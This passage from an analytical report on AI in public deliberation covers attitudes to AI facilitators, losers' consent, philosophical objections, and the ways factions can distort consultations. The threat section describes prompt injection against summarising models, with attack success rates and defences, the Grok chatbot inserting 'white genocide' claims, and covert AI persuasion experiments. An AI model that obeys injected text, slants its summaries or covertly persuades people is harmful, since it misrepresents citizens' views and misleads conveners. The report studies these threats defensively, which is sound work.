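Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is precisely measured but fairly small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness to take part and 0.22 for expected quality. Even with human facilitators, fewer than half of the answers showed willingness. The penalty was clear for summarising contributions, structuring arguments and combining opinions, the tasks developers most want to give to AI. Respondents rated AI and humans about the same for fact-checking.

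The penalty on willingness varied considerably with attitudes to AI. It grew by 0.13 for each point on a scale of how risky people thought AI was for society. It shrank by 0.07 for each point of perceived benefit and by 0.10 for each point on a scale of how readily people attributed human qualities to AI, such as a sense of humour. By these estimates, someone who rated AI's risk to society two points above average would have a penalty of about 0.56, while someone who rated it two points below average would have almost none. Attitudes to technology in general had no detectable effect on the penalty.

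The researchers also asked people who had at least once shown little or no interest to explain why. Of these 761 respondents, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted the answers into categories.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who aren't. Balancing a panel by age, region and education would not correct for this. The problem would be worst in a consultation about AI itself, such as the ones in California and Snohomish County. If the convener announced that AI would run the discussion, some of the people most worried about AI might decline to take part, and the result would be more favourable to AI than public opinion is.

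### What a reaction to a description can't show

Nobody in the German experiment used an AI facilitator, so the results don't show how participants would have judged one after using it. People might come to like a tool that summarised their views well, or become more hostile to one that got them wrong. Stated interest is also a poor guide to who would spend an evening taking part.

The study design may have exaggerated the penalty, because respondents could compare both kinds of description, whereas a real invitation describes only one process. The choice between AI and human facilitators is also somewhat artificial for very large consultations, where most comments may go unread without an AI summary.

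Still, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch are right that people normally decide whether to join on the basis of a short description. Experiments with volunteers who have already agreed to take part can't detect those who would have refused, so AI facilitation could discourage some people from joining even if it satisfies most of those who try it. This may explain why Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's findings differ so much from DeepMind's, whose participants often preferred the machine's statements and said they liked the process. Tessler and colleagues also cite Stanford's automated moderator, which participants rated about as highly as human moderators on several measures of quality.

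Other research suggests that people object less when AI has a limited role. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment on decisions in public administration. Participants saw AI as less legitimate than human decision-makers overall, but the gap narrowed when AI supported a human decision. They consistently judged fully autonomous decisions illegitimate. In a 2024 Portuguese survey, transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust. Both studies were about government agencies, but they give conveners a reason to say plainly which tasks a model performs and who can overrule it.

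### Accepting a decision after losing

In a deadlock, the losing side's acceptance matters most. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who didn't get what they wanted still regard the decision as fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase this consent by showing people the experiences behind opposing views.

In one experiment, researchers recruited 181 people online and randomly varied whether each person was interviewed by an AI and whether they explored a display of other people's views. The interview lasted about 45 minutes and covered the person's life and their experience of three issues: the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic workers. A language model then used the transcripts to predict how strongly each interviewee would support a given proposal.

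People who saw the display first voted on the proposal themselves. They then saw the interviewees arranged by predicted support and had to open three profiles representing different positions. The profiles included recordings of the interviewees describing their experiences. Interviewees could correct the position the model gave them. Finally, a screen showed the majority's decision.

Everyone in the experiment encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the display still rated the process as more legitimate, trusted it more, and saw other people as more rational and more worthy of respect. But they were not consistently more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, apparently because the display sometimes drew attention to divisions.

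The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the decisions had no consequences. Unlike someone who loses a mock vote on the minimum wage, a taxi driver who loses a real dispute may lose income for years. If hearing sympathetic stories makes people more willing to accept defeat, it may do so even when the decision was unfair, and a convener could display such stories to make a bad decision easier to accept. Measuring perceived legitimacy is therefore useful, but it can't replace examining how the convener set the question and counted the votes.

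Outside experiments, people often judge a process by what they expect it to produce. Pilet, Bol and Vittori surveyed people in 15 Western European countries for *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*. Support for assemblies was higher among people who held anti-elite views or felt less politically competent, but it often depended on expecting a favourable policy. People with that expectation may withdraw their support if an assembly recommends something they dislike. High approval before a consultation is therefore weak evidence that the losing side will accept the result.

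### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

Some philosophers object to AI-drafted agreement even if everyone accepts it. For Jürgen Habermas, a collective decision gains legitimacy when free and equal citizens give one another reasons and answer objections in public. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine leaves this out. Because participants take part in private, they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. If they change position, they have been persuaded by a text that software selected for its predicted support, rather than directly by a fellow citizen.

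Palomo Hernández also objects that deliberation should help people work out what they ought to want, and that a prediction of what they will endorse can't do that for them.

Palomo Hernández adds that DeepMind's researchers misread Habermas on agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas describes consensus as "unattainable". He asks participants to argue with a willingness to reach agreement, though they may never reach it. Any decision and the procedure that produced it must stay open to challenge. Palomo Hernández also notes that the machine has no place for parties, unions or movements, which connect a small discussion to the wider public.

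Sætra has a related objection, that people sit in isolated pods and deal only with a machine. He thinks democracy depends heavily on the friction of meeting opponents, because disagreement and emotion show people what others value. DeepMind's researchers measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another, so the experiments can't show whether he is right.

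Tessler and colleagues reply that people remain in charge. Participants write the opinions, criticise the draft and vote on it, and they can reject any statement the machine proposes. Privacy may also make people more candid. Tessler and colleagues accept that trust and empathy may suffer without personal contact, but they regard it as an open empirical question whether a good proposal, or its later acceptance, depends on trust and empathy.

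Most of DeepMind's groups were still divided at the end, contrary to Palomo Hernández's claim that the design rules out ending without an agreement. His criticism that the system simply maximises average satisfaction fits the 2022 version better than the later one, which uses rankings.

The central objection still holds after these corrections. Participants can pass reasons to one another through their critiques, but only by way of the machine's next draft. The person who raised a point can't see whether others understood it, and the others can't answer. This is more troubling given DeepMind's control condition, in which people read one another's opinions without a common draft and did not move closer together. It is unclear whether the draft helped by presenting the reasons better or by using wording that people disliked less.

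How much it matters that participants have not debated each other depends on how the AI-drafted statement is used. Human mediators also carry proposals between parties in separate rooms, and few people would call a labour settlement illegitimate for that reason. But union negotiators must then defend the terms to their members, who can question them and vote the deal down. An AI-drafted statement could be tested the same way if the convener used it as the agenda for a public meeting, as vTaiwan did with its Polis results. If a government instead presented the statement as the considered judgement of the public, it would be claiming the authority of a debate its citizens never had.

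## How organised factions can distort the result, and the defences

Organised groups can gain more by controlling the result of a consultation when a government gives that result more authority. They can interfere at several points, from recruiting participants to writing the summary.

| Threat | Where it enters | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilised real supporters | Recruitment | A French consultation in 2018–19 |
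| Fake accounts | Joining | An American consultation in 2017 |
| Floods of similar statements | Submission | The same American consultation, and simulations |
| Insincere votes | Voting | Tests on real data from the social network X |
| Text aimed at the summarising model | Drafting | Laboratory tests |
| An operator who slants the model | The model's instructions | Persuasion experiments, and one incident outside deliberation |

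The documented cases in public consultations involve mobilised supporters and fake comments. Evidence on insincere votes, hostile text and slanted models comes mostly from demonstrations that such attacks can work. These do not show that anyone has used them on a consultation, although a successful attack might go unnoticed.

### When mobilisation is ordinary politics

In December 2018, during the yellow-vest protests, France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, opened an online consultation. By CESE's count, more than 31,000 people took part in three weeks and cast 260,000 votes. The protesters' demands were largely economic, but the most popular proposal was to repeal the 2013 law that legalised same-sex marriage. The Catholic Herald reports that some commentators attributed this to a campaign by La Manif pour tous, a Catholic-led family movement.

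Participation surged near the end. CESE's interim notice *« Gilets jaunes »* (2019) reports just over 12,000 participants on 2 January, two days before voting closed. A campaign could explain the surge, but so could press coverage or the deadline.

If La Manif pour tous did rally its supporters, it did what unions, charities and parties do before a vote. Its supporters were using the consultation as CESE intended, as long as they were real people who each took part once. vTaiwan's organisers wanted this kind of turnout for the Uber consultation, and Tang spoke of involving "literally all the drivers in Taiwan".

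Mobilisation becomes misleading when a convener presents the views of whoever turned up as those of the whole public. Besides using the online votes, CESE invited 28 people, chosen by lot, to help prepare its advice to the government.

Polis's consensus score is less sensitive to turnout than a simple vote count. If 90% of a group of drivers reject a proposal and 1,000 more drivers with the same mix of views join them, the group's rejection rate is still 90%. In the Uber vote, vTaiwan told participants that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. A large influx of voters can still change the map, because the software calculates its axes and groups from everyone's votes.

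### Fake participants

The best-known case of fake participation is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million, using real people's names without their consent. On the other side, one college student submitted more than 7.7 million under invented names. The consultation involved no deliberation, but governments now use language models to summarise consultation comments.

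Polis is vulnerable to fake accounts because it normally identifies participants only by a browser cookie. Gelauff excluded two Polis conversations from the main analysis because of doubts about the integrity of their votes, but doesn't describe what was wrong with the votes.

Coordinated accounts may belong to real people, so a filter that removes accounts for acting alike could remove members of a trade union as well as fakes. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) cites research that found little or no correlation between coordinated accounts and automated ones, and gives online fan communities as an example of harmless coordination.

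AI makes both real and fake campaigns cheaper. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that it lowers the cost of drafting proposals, mobilising supporters and personalising persuasion in citizens' initiatives, which put proposed laws to a public vote. His most alarming example is a fictional AI campaign for mass deportations in 2029.

Fake participants may also influence real ones. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to converge on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took for AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

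### What 100 hostile accounts can do

Group-informed consensus, Polis's score for agreement across opinion groups, is easier to attack than a simple vote count. Suppose the statement that scored 0.42 in the earlier example, with opinion groups of 200 and 100 people, is a compromise over a cycle lane. It has the support of 132 people in the larger group and 64 in the smaller one, or 65% overall.

A faction would need 300 opposing accounts to halve overall agreement, as many as there are real participants. It would need only about 100 to halve the score, if the software placed them all in the smaller group. Support in that group would fall from about 64% to 32%, and the score would fall in proportion.

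An organised faction can't directly choose which group the software assigns its accounts to, but it can influence the assignment by having them vote like members of the smaller group on other statements. The damage depends on which group the accounts end up in.

| Position of 100 hostile accounts | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.42 |
| All in the larger group | 0.28 |
| Half in each group | 0.23 |
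| All in the smaller group | 0.21 |
| In a third group of their own | 0.004 |

Overall agreement would be 49% in each of the four attacks. Regrouping could therefore weaken an attack, by moving the hostile accounts into the larger group, or make it much worse. If only 20 hostile accounts formed their own group, the score would fall to 0.02. Polis recalculates the number of groups with every new vote or statement (Tseng and Tang, 2018, interview), so even accounts that arrive late can change the grouping.

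The accounts would normally have to differ from everyone else on many statements to form their own group. Voting against everything would reduce every score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. But a party that benefits from deadlock might be happy with a report showing no consensus on anything.

The formula gives real minorities the same power. Twenty residents who would lose access to their homes could bring the score down to 0.02, just as 20 fake accounts could. A score that protects small groups from the majority gives them a veto that anyone who can imitate a small group can also use.

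Factions can also fake agreement. The other statement in that example had the support of 180 people in the larger group but only 20 in the smaller one, for a score of 0.18. If 51 of its supporters created extra accounts that joined the smaller group, endorsed it and didn't vote on the compromise, the statement would score higher than the compromise.

Community Notes, which publishes a note on X only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, has a similar weakness. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to appear to hold a chosen viewpoint. Together, the accounts appeared to cover most of the range of real users' viewpoints. If such accounts all endorsed the same note, the software would treat their support as agreement between opponents.

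Using real ratings, the researchers calculated that fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. In some cases, rating a note unhelpful raised its score. The tests covered only the core of the algorithm, not X's other protections against manipulation. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and the team has since added defences to the live system.

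Organised factions may also be able to suppress a note. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing. That is a large number of people on a national platform but may be only a few dozen in a local consultation.

### Floods of similar statements

A faction can also crowd out other people's arguments without casting false votes. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) simulated polls in which 1,000 artificial voters wrote and endorsed arguments. Each voter saw a short list of arguments from each side before voting. Up to a quarter of the voters belonged to a coordinated coalition, but nobody could vote twice or forge an endorsement.

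When coalition members wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to a popular one, other voters still saw as wide a range of reasons as before. That range shrank sharply when the members all repeated the same few reasons.

| Coalition's share of voters | Reasons seen, with defence | Reasons seen, without defence | Voters missing over half the reasons on at least one side, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
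| 0% | 82% | 81% | 12% |
| 5% | 71% | 59% | 13% |
| 15% | 52% | 34% | 58% |
| 25% | 37% | 22% | 98% |

An argument gains credit in the software's ranking by linking to others that people have endorsed. If every copy that links to a popular argument receives that argument's full credit, copies fill the top of the list. The defence bases the credit on how many different people assert the same link, so a copy with one author receives about a thousandth as much. Coalition members could try to get around this by all asserting the same links, but doing so weakened their attack in the simulations and would leave a visible pattern in the public record.

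Even with the defence, a coalition of 15% did considerable damage. The damage was also uneven. Although the average was 52%, most voters saw fewer than half the reasons on at least one side.

Syed and colleagues also separated the effect of posting often from that of posting the same thing, which accounted for about four-fifths of the harm. Choosing arguments at random worked slightly better against the largest coalition, showing voters 44% of the reasons compared with 37%, but mostly by showing arguments that few people had endorsed.

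These figures come from artificial voters and a ranking rule that Polis doesn't use. But Polis might have a related problem because it gives new statements extra priority. A steady supply of near-copies could take up much of the few minutes a typical participant spends voting.

### Text aimed at the summarising model

When a language model summarises opinions or drafts a common statement, a participant can submit text meant to direct the model rather than express a view, which security researchers call prompt injection. In work from October 2026, Gudiño-Rosero tested it on opinions from DeepMind's British experiments with the Habermas Machine.

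The test covered 62 policy questions and seven fairly small models. Each model wrote a statement for a group of about five people, then wrote another after hostile text had replaced one person's opinion. A classifier labelled each statement as supporting the proposal, opposing it or ambiguous. An attack counted as successful if it changed the label. The analysis included only cases in which the model had correctly reflected the majority before the attack.

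Closely balanced groups were the most vulnerable. When hostile text promoted a proposal, 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones became supportive. Text against a proposal was less effective, turning 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposition. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false experts or invented statistics. In nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that support independence from the UK.

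This is a problem for using such models in deadlocks, where opinion is often closely divided, because a single hostile contribution could make a balanced group appear to have reached a clear position.

Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences, one after another, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

| Defences in place | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector that deletes hostile text | 47.7% |
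| Detector and structured inputs | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured inputs and training | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the hostile texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the failure rate fell by only about ten points, so most of the remaining failures probably had another cause. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models are poor at the counting needed to apply a majority rule, so the model may often have miscounted the remaining opinions even after the hostile one was removed.

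Structured inputs replace each person's text with a position and a few bullet points written by another model. This makes hostile wording less likely to reach the drafting model, but it loses nuance and may introduce errors. Another defence is training, which rewarded the model for listing each person's position and working out the majority before drafting. A model given a calculator for the count instead of this training still had a failure rate of 29.6%.

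The full set of defences also changed the verdict on about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Another drawback is that the training teaches the model to follow the majority. That makes its output easier to check, but a mediator looking for terms that a minority can accept needs to do more than identify the majority view. Attackers can also study any public detector and write text to evade it, so the 99% detection rate may not last.

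The failure rates don't apply directly to the Habermas Machine or to the best current models. Participants in the Habermas Machine rank and criticise the drafts, and most would notice a statement that contradicted their views. The danger is greater when a model summarises thousands of comments for an official and none of the commenters check the result.

### An operator who slants the model

A platform's operator writes the model's instructions, so it can slant the model without hiding anything in a participant's comment. Crude attempts can be easy to notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on subjects such as baseball. A deliberation platform could slant its model much more subtly, for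 example by having it describe one side's arguments in more detail.

Organised factions could use AI to persuade participants, and current models are persuasive enough for this to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

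The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can provide quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human speed and message length, AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do the same covertly in everyday use. They recruited 3,160 people to use their chatbot platform and, after four weeks, randomly assigned some to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. After eight weeks, support for a specific payment had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A broader measure of attitudes showed a small shift from the covert version.

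The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of users never had a conversation in which basic income came up. This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots but much less so about deliberation platforms, where everyone comes to discuss the chosen subject.

A smaller test in the same project is closer to deliberation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was told either to be balanced or to present a more positive view. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income, and some of that shift remained three weeks later.

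Operators can also slant a discussion by accident. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the facilitator's summaries shifted money between charities, although nobody had told it to favour any of them. Limiting the length of an AI facilitator's messages would be a simple precaution. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, limiting both length and speed made AI about 4 points less persuasive, though participants also received less information.

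### Identity checks and votes for the status quo

Identity checks are the most direct defence against fake accounts, but they can't stop real people from voting insincerely or repeating one another's arguments. In the flooding simulations, the coalitions did damage even though identity checks worked perfectly. Checks may also reduce participation. Some people would leave rather than upload a passport for a visit that lasts less than four minutes. Others, such as Uber drivers without the right licence, might not want the transport ministry to know who they are. An independent body could verify people and hide their names from the convener, but participants would then have to trust that body.

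If fake accounts still get through, organisers can make proposals harder to pass. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies a rule that adds automatic votes for the status quo. Suppose 1,000 accounts vote on a proposal and up to 100 may be fake. If 100 votes are added for the status quo, the proposal can pass only if more than half of the real voters support it.

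But if the fakes vote against the proposal, its supporters now need more than 550 of the 900 real votes, or about 61%, compared with about 56% without the automatic votes. If many real voters abstain, organisers need to add more automatic votes to get the same protection. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can offer a better trade-off when there is no limit on which real voters might abstain. This defence is poorly suited to breaking a deadlock, because it gives extra votes to the side that wants no change.

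### Sortition and limits on posting

Sortition keeps out fake accounts and mobilised crowds, but it also excludes most people who want to contribute, and organised groups can still lobby those selected. A compromise is to let anyone submit statements, then have both the public and a randomly selected panel vote on them. If a proposal wins 70% support in the open vote and 35% on the panel, the open vote is probably unrepresentative, though the convener can't tell whether the cause is fraud or enthusiasm. The panel would have to be fairly large, because a random sample of 28 people, the size of CESE's group, has a margin of error of almost 19 points.

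Limits on how often people can post are easy to impose, but Syed and colleagues' results suggest that such limits would prevent only a small part of the harm from flooding. Merging near-identical statements removes the repetition directly, but whoever merges them has to decide which differences matter.

### Open data and independent reruns

Open data helps both attackers and auditors. X publishes the ratings and code behind Community Notes, with a 48-hour delay on the ratings, so anyone can estimate how the system classifies an account. The same openness allowed Selvam and colleagues to find the weakness and propose fixes. A consultation lasting a week or two could release its data after voting closed, when attackers could no longer use it to adjust their votes. It could also hide the opinion map until then, but participants could not see where they agreed while they could still respond.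 In a small town, even anonymous voting records may identify someone whose views are unusual enough.

Independent analysts can also use published data to recalculate the result without suspicious accounts. In the cycle-lane example, an analyst might notice that 100 accounts had arrived within an hour and voted almost identically. Removing them would restore the compromise's score to 0.42. But the same pattern could come from 100 members of a residents' association voting after a meeting. The convener should therefore publish its rules for excluding accounts before voting starts. Otherwise, it could choose rules that discard inconvenient votes. Recalculation also depends on good records, and Gelauff recommends that platforms log what each participant saw and how the settings changed.

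An analyst can test an AI-written statement by redrafting it with a different model or by leaving out one contribution at a time. If the conclusion reverses whenever a particular contribution is missing, someone should read that contribution. The contribution may be sincere, since one opinion can legitimately tip a closely divided group, so a person has to make the final judgement.

Fake agreement is easier to expose than fake opposition. If the organisations on each side have to endorse the terms publicly, a compromise that only fake accounts supported will quickly fail. But if a faction uses 100 fake accounts to vote down a genuine compromise, the organisers may see only a low score and never put the terms to the parties.
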